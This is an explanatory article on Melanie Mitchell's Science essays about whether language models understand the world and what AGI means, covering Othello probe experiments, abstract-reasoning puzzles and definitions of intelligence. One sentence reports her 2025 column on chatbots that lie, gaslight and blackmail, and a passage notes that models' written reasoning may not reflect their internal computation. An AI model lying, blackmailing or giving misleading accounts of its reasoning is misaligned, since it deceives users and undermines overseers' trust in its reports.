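# Melanie Mitchell's Science essays on AI understanding and artificial general intelligence

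## Who wrote the essays, and the debate they entered

Melanie Mitchell is an American computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico that studies complex systems. The journal *Science* published her short essay "AI's challenge of understanding the world" in November 2023 and her "Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence" in March 2024. The 2023 essay deals largely with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. LLMs are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to follow instructions. The 2024 essay is about the meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI with roughly the breadth of human intelligence.

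### From Copycat to *Science*

Mitchell came to these questions through the study of analogy. She built a program called Copycat for her doctorate at the University of Michigan, which she finished in 1990 under Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The dissertation title, as given in her *Curriculum Vita*, calls Copycat a model of "high-level perception and conceptual slippage in analogy-making".

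Copycat worked on letter puzzles. If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to? Most people answer ijl, because they read the rule as "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". That rule fails for xyz, since nothing comes after z. One elegant answer is wyz, which treats z as the mirror image of a, so the change starts from the other end of the string and steps backwards instead of forwards. Swapping a concept for a neighbouring one to fit the situation, such as "last" for "first" or "successor" for "predecessor", is called "slippage". Much of Mitchell's later criticism of LLMs concerns the same ability to carry an idea over to a case that looks different on the surface.

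She later wrote books on genetic algorithms and complexity, taught at Portland State University from 2004 to 2020, and in 2019 published *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* for general readers. Her research since then has mostly concerned abstraction, the ability to draw a general concept from a few examples and apply it to new ones. Her own list of publications includes ConceptARC (2023), a set of visual puzzles grouped by the concept needed to solve them, and two papers on testing abstract reasoning, both for the 2026 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. In a Quanta Magazine podcast episode that year, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, she was still arguing that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition.

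Both *Science* essays carry the label "Expert Voices", which the journal gives to signed commentary columns. Each is well under two thousand words long and reports no new experiments. They are informed arguments based on other people's studies, which they link to, and are only as strong as those studies. Mitchell lists them on her website under essays and reviews. She lists a different 2023 *Science* article, in which she and fifteen co-authors called for better reporting of AI test results, under academic papers.

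Mitchell wrote seven of the essays between July 2023 and July 2025. Her newsletter described the job as four columns a year, but she wrote fewer, with three in 2024. The series began with *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (2023), on why exam scores and fluent conversation are weak evidence of intelligence. The essays on understanding and on AGI came next. In August 2024 she asked whether any machine had passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. That November she wrote about the clashing metaphors people use for LLMs. In a passage in RightsTech's *The metaphors of artificial intelligence* (2024), she treats them as a sign of how much experts disagree about what sort of intelligence these systems have. The March 2025 column explained "reasoning models", which are LLMs that write out intermediate steps before they answer. The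 last, in July 2025, was about chatbots that lie and otherwise misbehave, as she told her newsletter readers in *Lying, gaslighting, & blackmailing* (2025).

### How a language model gets its abilities

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, which the company OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. To train such a network, developers cut text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and give the network a stretch of text. The network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then looks up the token that really did come next and computes a penalty:

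penalty = −log p(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

The penalty is about 0.7 if the network gave the actual token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave only 0.01. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens.

Nobody writes grammar, facts or rules of inference into the network. If it has any of these, it is because they help lower the penalty. Given the unfinished sentence "She left the ice cream in the sun, and ten minutes later it had", a network could put a high probability on "melted" because it has some internal representation of heat and what heat does to frozen things, or because "ice cream", "sun" and "melted" often appear close together in its training text, and the penalty would be the same either way.

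This first stage produces a base model, which does little except continue text. Given a question, it may continue with more questions. Developers therefore train it further, typically on examples of instructions with good replies and then on people's ratings of competing replies. Reasoning models also start from a base model. In a passage quoted in New Savanna's *What's going on inside so-called "reasoning model" LLMs* (2025), Mitchell gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built its reasoning model on its own base model, V3. In this later training, developers commonly reward a model when its final answer to a mathematics or programming problem passes a check. "It only predicts the next word" therefore describes current systems incompletely, though they still produce their output one token at a time.

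Further training does not remove the ambiguity of the ice-cream sentence, because training selects for fluent text, which several quite different internal mechanisms could produce. People also tend to decide too quickly that a system understands. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that filled in sentence templates, and some users felt that it understood them. Researchers now call this tendency the Eliza effect. In the experiment described in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, judges took ELIZA for the human 23 percent of the time. They chose GPT-4o, a far more capable OpenAI model, about as often (21 percent) when it had no instructions to play a character. Gullibility explains only part of ELIZA's result, since many judges chose it because it seemed too sarcastic or rude to be an AI.

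In her first column, Mitchell gave reasons to be cautious about exam results, which look like a way to avoid relying on subjective impressions. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, did very well on the bar exam and other standardized tests, but a model's training data may include the test questions. Critics of OpenAI's results noted that on one programming benchmark (a fixed set of test items for comparing systems), GPT-4 did substantially better on problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, than on later ones. Small changes in wording can also affect a model's answers. After a business-school professor gave ChatGPT an A+ on an exam question, Mitchell posed another question about the same concept and got an incoherent reply. This was only one question, and she quotes researchers in the same column who warn against relying on "anecdotal examples".

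Controlled experiments are stronger evidence. One researcher gave GPT-4 forty "false-belief" tasks of the kind psychologists use with children. In one, Sam reads the label "chocolate" on a closed bag that really holds popcorn, and the model must complete a sentence about what Sam believes is inside. GPT-4 solved nearly all forty, and the researcher concluded that it could represent other people's beliefs. A second group systematically varied the tasks and found that GPT-4 and other models seemed to rely on "shallow heuristics" instead.

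An older and clearer example is BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. It came close to human scores on a benchmark where the solver reads a short argument and picks which of two statements fits it. Researchers noticed that certain words, such as "not", helped to predict the right choice. When they rebuilt the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing. Relying on such cues is usually called shortcut learning. All of these failures occurred in models from 2023 or earlier and should not be read as a description of today's systems. The particular results have not lasted as well as the method, which is to change features that shouldn't matter and check whether the score drops.

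### Two camps and a third possibility

Before she began the columns, Mitchell surveyed the wider debate with David Krakauer, a colleague at the Santa Fe Institute. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022; published in PNAS in 2023) describes how LLMs ended a general agreement in the field. Until recently, hardly anyone thought that AI programs that could recognize faces or translate sentences understood what a face or a sentence was. In a 2022 poll of 480 researchers who work on language processing, 51 percent said that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49 percent said it could not. The question was about what is possible in principle, and respondents had to decide for themselves what "non-trivial" meant. The even split probably reflects disagreement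 about the word "understand" at least as much as disagreement about any particular machine.

Those who said that LLMs do understand, or soon would, pointed mainly to performance. GPT-3 did surprisingly well on standard tests of language understanding, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and Google's larger PaLM often equalled or beat people on them. Scores kept rising as models and training sets grew, and some researchers expected that growth alone would lead to human-level understanding. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, concluded from long conversations with the company's LaMDA system that such models really do understand many concepts. There was also a philosophical argument, based on the view that a concept gets its content from its relations to other concepts, the way "aunt" depends on "sister" and "parent". If that view is right, a system that has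 captured enough of those relations from text has captured an important part of meaning, even without a body.

The opposing camp denied that a model could gain understanding from text alone. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that training on text teaches a model the form of language but not its meaning. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, however long it was trained. Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate the point with the word "tickle". A person who understands the word connects it with a sensation, while an LLM can connect it only with other words. Others in this camp thought it was a mistake to describe LLMs in terms of intelligence, and compared them to libraries or encyclopedias. In response to the test scores, sceptics cited the Eliza effect and shortcuts like the ones BERT used.

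Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that any test may contain subtle statistical patterns that would let a large enough model score almost perfectly without humanlike understanding. If so, no score could ever count as evidence of understanding. That is a weakness in the sceptical position, because no test result could disprove it. They seem to recognise the problem, because they ask whether such patterns should still be called "spurious" if a system could use them to do everything that people do with concepts. The solution is to examine how a model gets its answers as well as its scores, as researchers did in an experiment with the board game Othello that Mitchell discusses in her November 2023 essay.

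Mitchell and Krakauer draw on cognitive science for their own account of human understanding. People have concepts, which the two describe as mental models of things, situations and events in the world, and of themselves. Because these models include causes, people can use them to predict, imagine how things might have gone otherwise, test a guess by acting on it, and explain the result to someone else. The models are also compact. For example, Ptolemy needed circles upon circles to track the planets, Kepler replaced them with ellipses, and Newton explained the ellipses with gravity.

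Mitchell and Krakauer then consider a possibility that neither camp had emphasized. LLMs may lack such concepts and yet, by exploiting correlations on a scale no person could manage, gain abilities that should count as a new, nonhuman kind of understanding. They mention two DeepMind systems, AlphaZero, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Observers have seen the skill of both systems in their domains as an alien form of intuition. This view replaces the question of whether a system understands with questions about which kind of understanding it has and what that kind is good for. Mitchell and Krakauer expect LLMs to do best on problems where there is a lot of recorded knowledge and performance is what matters. They expect people to do best on problems with little available knowledge and strong causal mechanisms.

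The suggestion is attractive, partly because it turns a dispute over a word into something researchers can investigate. But it is less neutral than it looks. Mitchell and Krakauer side with the sceptics in stating that current systems lack the abilities that come with causal models, apart from "limited sparks" in the largest. Later results also cast doubt on their forecast about who will do best at what. By the summer of 2026, Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, listed among AI's achievements gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and help in solving long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. Stored knowledge surely contributes to such work, but it is hard to see how it could be enough.

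The two *Science* essays address separate parts of this unresolved debate. In November 2023 Mitchell asked whether systems trained to predict tokens have formed internal models of the world like the ones people rely on, and what would count as evidence of this. In March 2024 she asked what AI researchers mean by general intelligence, and whether people who study human and animal minds would recognize it.

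## Do language models understand the world?

Mitchell opens her November 2023 essay with a complaint from a Tesla owner whose self-driving system kept stopping abruptly at one place. He eventually noticed a roadside billboard there showing a sheriff holding up a stop sign. The car's vision system had correctly identified the sign but not its context. Human drivers don't need a special rule about billboards because they know what stop signs are for and who puts them up.

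Mitchell thinks that AI systems lack the rich world models that drivers rely on in such cases. A world model is an internal representation of how some part of the world works, and she means the causal mental models that she and Krakauer described in their survey. A driver can use one to predict what will happen if she brakes, to plan in an unfamiliar situation, or to ask what would have happened if she hadn't stopped in time. Mitchell grants that researchers still dispute how brains implement such models.

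The Tesla story is only an illustration, since a car's vision system is not a language model. For LLMs, Mitchell points to studies in which they did badly on problems unlike their training data, to their tendency to invent answers, and to how easily hostile prompts mislead them. All of this is evidence about behaviour, and it doesn't show whether LLMs have a patchy world model or none at all, because either kind of system would fail in these ways.

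### Sutskever's argument from compression

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the best-known case for the opposite view in March 2023, the day after the company released GPT-4. In the conversation transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he said that a network trained to predict text learns more than the statistical correlations it appears to learn, because to compress those correlations really well it has to learn "some representation of the process that produced the text". He called text a projection of the world and said that the process behind it includes people with hopes and motivations.

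A network could store separately that ice cream melts in the sun, that butter melts in a pan and that snowmen shrink in March, but a single representation of heat would cover all three, take up less room, and also work for combinations that nobody has written down. Training rewards lower prediction error on an enormous range of text, so it should favour the general representation. On this view, the contrast between "mere statistics" and understanding is false, because very good statistics require understanding. Sutskever also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he disputed the claim that next-token prediction can never surpass human performance. He argued that a good enough predictor could work out what an exceptionally wise person would do, even if no such person had ever lived.

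The argument shows that a world model would help with prediction, but not that training will produce one. A network with billions of parameters has room for a very long list of special cases, and if the list predicts nearly as well, training may produce that instead. Someone has to look inside a network to settle the question.

### The Othello experiment

Mitchell's main evidence comes from researchers who did this with the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show which player holds each square.

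Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, on 20 million Othello games they had generated from random legal moves. They gave it only the move lists, with one token per move, and no information about boards, colours or rules. Mitchell writes that the network chose among 64 possible tokens. The paper gives 60, because the four central squares are occupied from the start and can't be played, but the error doesn't affect her argument.

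After training, the network's first choice was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained copy. To test whether it had memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still 0.02 percent.

They then trained probes, small networks that used the larger network's internal activity to classify a given square as black, white or empty. The simplest kind, a linear probe, can only add up weighted signals, and its error rate never fell below 20 percent. On an untrained network it was about 27 percent, so training the network seemed to have made little difference. With one extra layer, the probes' error rate fell to 1.7 percent at the network's seventh layer, but stayed near 26 percent on an untrained network.

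A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the internal activity. They picked a square, changed its contents in the encoded board, and let the network finish its computation. The edit repeatedly applied this step:

new activity = old activity − α × (gradient of the probe's penalty for the altered board)

Here α is a small step size, and the gradient is the direction in which the penalty rises fastest. Moving the other way makes the probe output the altered board. If the network used the encoded board, its predictions should switch to moves that are legal on the altered one, and they did. Scored against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, which could not have appeared in the network's training. For those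 boards, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

Mitchell calls the Othello result a "fascinating proof of principle". It shows that training on token sequences can produce a useful internal model of a simple world that nobody built in. She sees a wide gap between that and Sutskever's claim about the real world and its inhabitants. Even for Othello, she wants a humanlike model to represent more than the state of the board. It should encode the rules, support reasoning about strategy, cope with moves very different from those in training, adapt to new variants of the game, and help the system explain its decisions. Requiring strategy is unfair to this network, because it was trained on random games, which contain no strategy to learn. Adaptation is a fairer test, and later researchers came close to running it.

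### For and against a coherent model

Mitchell was unimpressed at first. In her February 2025 newsletter post *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, she explains that a powerful probe might compute the board from a compressed list of moves, even if the network itself does not represent the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, addressed this objection by using linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75 percent to as much as 99.6 percent. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed.

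Other findings make the network's model of the board look less tidy. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often worked out the legal moves before it had finished computing the board, so it must have had another way to find them. Mitchell's post describes 2024 work by a group of student researchers, who found neurons that implement narrow local rules. One of them amounts to "if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". Together, many such rules, some of them contradictory, produce a board that is nearly always right. The students called this a "bag of heuristics", and Mitchell compares it to Ptolemy's astronomy. She doubts that it would carry over to a ten-by-ten board. The comparison to Ptolemy may be a little unfair, because an eight-layer transformer cannot replay a 60-move game one move at a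 time as a person would, so it has to use shortcuts.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested coherence by examining the networks' outputs. If two different openings lead to the same position, a network with a proper model of the board should allow the same continuations after both. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 out of 1. A second network, which Li and colleagues had trained on about 112,000 championship games, scored zero, even though the two had looked similar on the usual tests. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan. One of these found the shortest route 97 percent of the time, but when the researchers forced a detour at one turn in a hundred, the share of valid routes fell from 99 percent to about two-thirds.

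The study closest to Mitchell's demand for adaptation is *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), which tests whether a trained network uses its world model when it learns something new. The researchers gave Othello networks a few examples of new tasks that depended on the board. The networks tended to treat different positions as alike if the same moves were legal in both, instead of generalizing according to the board. Another network in the study predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly, but when the researchers trained it further to predict gravitational forces, its answers implied a different and nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

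Sutskever was therefore right that predicting tokens can produce an internal model of whatever generated them, which many sceptics had denied. Mitchell was also right that such a model can be good enough for the training task but of little use for anything else. However, all of these networks were small and narrow, and a model trained on most of what people have written may not share their limits.

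### Right answers from unintended rules

Mitchell's own group has studied the question in larger models by asking them to state the rule behind each answer. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used the 480 puzzles of ConceptARC, 30 for each of 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The study first appeared in October 2025 as *Do AI models perform human-like abstract reasoning across modalities?* Its new title, in the version for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, refers to a distinction in cognitive science between performance, the score on a test, and competence, the ability the test is meant to measure.

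The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They received the grids either as images or as tables of numbers, with a number for each colour. The researchers then judged by hand whether each stated rule matched the concept that the puzzle's designers had in mind. These are the results with a medium amount of reasoning and access to programming tools:

| | Correct, grids as numbers | Correct, grids as images | Correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
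|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | about 27% (numbers) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | about 27% (numbers) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | about 19% (numbers) |
| People | not tested | 73% | about 7% (images) |

In one puzzle the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. This fits the examples and happens to give the right answer, but it depends on the arbitrary choice of a number for each colour. When the puzzles were presented as images, by contrast, o3's score understated its grasp of the concepts, because it stated the intended rule for 40 percent of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29 percent.

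The comparison with people has weaknesses. People saw images, and nobody knows whether they would also look for numerical patterns if given only tables of numbers. Beger and colleagues concede this, but reply that they are challenging other researchers' inference of humanlike abstraction from high scores on tests with the same number tables. They also could not classify about 19 percent of the rules people gave for correct answers. Also, a stated rule may not be the one that produced the answer. The rules matched the models' grids in more than 90 percent of the cases the group checked, but a rule made up afterwards could match too.

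In a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell places such findings in a wider pattern that AI researchers call "jagged intelligence", in which a system is excellent at some problems and poor at others that people consider similar. In one of her examples, researchers at Apple took a school word problem about picking kiwis and added that five of the kiwis were rather small. The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count, but every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with such additions.

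She also explains why benchmarks tend to hide jaggedness. Most report only accuracy, which doesn't show whether a system would still answer correctly if the wording changed. A system can also be right for the wrong reason. One network that classified photographs of skin lesions had learned to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer, because doctors often put rulers beside malignant lesions. And exams written for people assume that the candidate hasn't memorized much of the internet. Mitchell concludes that whatever world models these systems have, "those internal models are not like ours". Sutskever partly agrees. In a November 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", though he still held that they learn about the world.

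### What the 2026 results change

The year's most relevant test is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so the system must discover the rules and the goal by playing. At launch, people could solve all of the games, while the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz gives 79 percent on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In 2023, Mitchell named flexible adaptation to new variants of a game as a hallmark of understanding that AI had not yet reached. She described it as something a system does, so a score can count as evidence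 of it, and her essay is out of date on this point. But the 30-point difference between Astra's scores on the two setups suggests that the ability still depends a good deal on the software around the model.

Also in November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was found with Claude, the company's model, and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof did not exist before, so no model could have retrieved it from its training data. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati suggests that reasoning models work by "approximate retrieval", combining remembered patterns of steps into results that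 someone can then verify. If Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis this way, retrieval is much more powerful than the word suggests.

Neither achievement makes the systems consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86 percent when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception errors made up 73 percent of the wrong answers, which fits the poor results with images in Mitchell's study.

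Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that a well-known Apple paper on the failures of reasoning models was "wrong". He said its results came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. A similar objection could apply to Beger and colleagues, who acknowledge that they also tested only models from 2025. Today's systems may not give unintended rules as often as o3 did. Still, *Humanity's First Exam* found inconsistency in far newer models, and a better score would not by itself show what rule a model had used.

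Mitchell no longer disputes the performance. When Quanta Magazine asked her what researchers know about AI reasoning, she began with "It works." She added that the text a model writes while reasoning may not reflect what goes on inside it, and that much of this text can be removed without harm. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30 to 60 percent of the steps in such text had almost no effect on the answer. The evidence therefore still supports her on another item from her 2023 list, the ability to explain one's own decisions. It also counts somewhat against her group's method, which relies on models' written accounts of the rules they used.

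Direct evidence about internal models comes mostly from small networks that researchers can train and inspect, while the impressive scores come from commercial systems whose workings are trade secrets. The largest models may therefore have built the kind of general world model that the Othello network lacked, or they may have an immense bag of heuristics. Mitchell says that how much this matters depends on the use. Scientists rely on AlphaFold's predictions without knowing how it makes them, and a computer can check a Lean proof no matter what produced it. But she wants systems to be right for the right reasons so that people can trust them where no such check exists.

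## What does artificial general intelligence mean?

Mitchell's March 2024 essay moves from what AI systems understand to their makers' goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI and DeepMind had both made AGI central to their stated missions, and Elon Musk had filed a lawsuit against OpenAI that depended partly on whether GPT-4 counted as AGI. Mitchell argues that people who use the term don't agree on its meaning. She adds that many AI researchers view intelligence in a way that people who study human and animal minds would not accept.

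### From any work to cognitive work

The founders of AI wanted machines that could do everything people do. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Five years later *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight, so Minsky was imagining one with a body and social skills.

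Neither prediction came true. For decades, the programs that worked were narrow, like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), Mitchell says that "AGI" caught on among computer scientists frustrated by this narrowing. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, calls the term "a pejorative" because it implied that everyone else was doing lesser work. The essay dates the term to the early 2000s, but *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites a definition from 1997.

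Winning at chess turned out to be much easier for machines than folding laundry, so definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks and kept only "cognitive" ones. Mitchell told Scientific American that AGI later came to mean the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

The two company definitions in Mitchell's essay differ in the tasks they cover, the performance they require, and whether the system must be autonomous. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, describes a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". OpenAI's charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hassabis includes unpaid tasks, such as following the plot of a novel, but leaves out manual work. He doesn't specify how well the system must perform or whether it must act without prompting. OpenAI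 requires autonomy and better-than-human results, but only in paid work, and Mitchell reads "most" as a way to exclude jobs that need a body. An assistant that handled every cognitive task about as well as an average person, but only when asked, would meet Hassabis's definition but not OpenAI's. A collection of specialized programs, each superb at one kind of office work, might meet only OpenAI's.

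*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that choosing which tasks count toward AGI expresses values. Counting only paid work assumes that other work matters less, and leaving out physical tasks ranks them below mental ones. Physical tasks are no harder to test. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, for example, proposed testing whether a machine can enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI by money alone, as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

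### Intelligence as a single score

Mitchell finds that much of this talk shares the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals or maximize reward. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter gave this optimization view its most exact form. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) surveyed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They treat reasoning, planning and learning as means to that end. They don't list the capacities an agent must have, because a machine might succeed through some that people lack.

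In their framework, an agent acts, and its environment returns an observation and a reward. Any game, puzzle or job can be an environment if someone specifies what it rewards, and the total reward in each can't exceed 1. The agent's score is:

score = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, which covers every environment a computer could simulate.

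Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter want to reward agents that make the simpler kind of guess.

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities 1, 3 and 3. Their weights are then 0.5, 0.125 and 0.125.

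| | First environment (weight 0.5) | Second (0.125) | Third (0.125) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist's reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Generalist's reward | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.45 |

The agent that can do only one thing scores higher than the agent that copes with everything, because excellence at one heavily weighted task can add more to a weighted total than breadth does. This is awkward for a measure of general intelligence.

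A defender of the measure would answer that three environments are too few. In the full sum, a specialist scores little more than the weight of its own specialty, which is usually tiny. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, which gains little even from perfect play because chess takes a fairly long program to describe. They rank it below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because the learner can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

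That deals with chess computers, but the result still depends heavily on the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet those at or below 100 determine almost the whole score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that justifies the weights.

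Complexity also depends on the "reference machine", roughly the programming language used to write the descriptions. If a different machine needed 3 bits to describe the first environment and only 1 for the second, the generalist would still score 0.45, but the specialist's score would fall to 0.125. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of machine can make any strategy a computer can carry out score as close to the maximum as one likes, and can make the ideal agent of Hutter's own theory score close to the minimum. They called the measure "entirely subjective". The machines in such proofs are contrived, and a natural choice of machine would rescue the measure, but they didn't see one.

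Mitchell writes that intelligence is not a quantity on a single scale that one can dial up and down. Some of the best evidence for this comes from a founder of the optimization view. That evidence is limited, because an agent that earns more reward than another in every environment scores higher however the environments are weighted. Comparisons become arbitrary only when each agent is better than the other at something, as is usually the case with people and current AI systems.

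### Does the biological view limit machines?

Mitchell describes intelligence as a complex mix of general and specialized abilities rather than something measured on a single scale. Most of these abilities are adapted to a particular evolutionary niche. Physical and emotional experience, society and culture all shape intelligence. She attributes this view to most cognitive scientists. Mitchell thinks that understanding other people, coordinating with them and learning from them probably contribute more to a person's success than individual "optimization power".

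The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems need different abilities, and these can conflict. For example, young children's minds change readily, which makes them quick learners but poor long-term planners.

Mitchell also writes that cognitive science has no rigorous definition of general intelligence. This leaves out psychometrics, the study of mental testing, which does have one, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes, though AI researchers have largely ignored it. People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, and psychometricians call the common factor *g*. But *g* gives little support to measuring machines on a single scale. It summarizes differences among people, who have similar brains, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that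 the correlations between test scores could have several causes. Abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in machines, and the jagged performance Mitchell describes suggests they often aren't.

All this evidence comes from people, and machines may not have the same needs. People who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess, but LLMs don't separate language and reasoning so cleanly, according to Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, quoted in George Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026). If machine intelligence isn't structured like human intelligence, it may not need a body.

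Lacking a body would limit machines only if a body provided something they could not get from text, images and software. It apparently does not in mathematics, where AI systems without bodies have reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The visual errors that leading models still make are better evidence for Mitchell's view, though more training on images and video might correct them. Her point about culture applies to machines more directly, because LLMs learn from text that human culture produced. This is a reason to expect their abilities to follow what people have recorded, but it doesn't imply that those abilities can't exceed the human level.

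Bowen Xu, a doctoral student working on AGI at Temple University, defended the field two days after the essay appeared, in a response (2024) published with a Chinese translation of the essay. Xu wrote that "general" in AGI research means general-purpose. A system may need bodily experience and specialized knowledge for each domain and still be general-purpose, as long as its way of learning is not tied to any one domain. He argued that researchers abstract the idea of intelligence from people, animals, swarms and perhaps aliens, deliberately leaving out biological detail. Xu also denied that AGI means superintelligence or the pursuit of a single goal.

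Xu reads Mitchell as saying that machines can't have intelligence, which is a stronger claim than she made. She reported that many scientists doubt whether the cognitive part of intelligence can be separated from the rest and captured in a machine without a body. Xu's reply explains why human dependence on a body doesn't settle whether a machine needs one, but it gives no threshold for deciding when a system is general enough. Xu agreed that the field still lacked a clear and rigorous definition.

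### Has AGI already arrived?

Four researchers in philosophy, linguistics and computer science argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that artificial general intelligence already exists. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) define it in a common way, as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They look for breadth across fields like mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth within each. According to Erika Johnson of their university, UC San Diego, they don't require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike design or superhuman ability, since no individual person is perfect or can do everything.

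They sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. They judge that leading models have reached the first two. They also argue that it is only fair to hold machines to the standard people use for one another, which is to infer general intelligence from behaviour without looking inside anyone's head.

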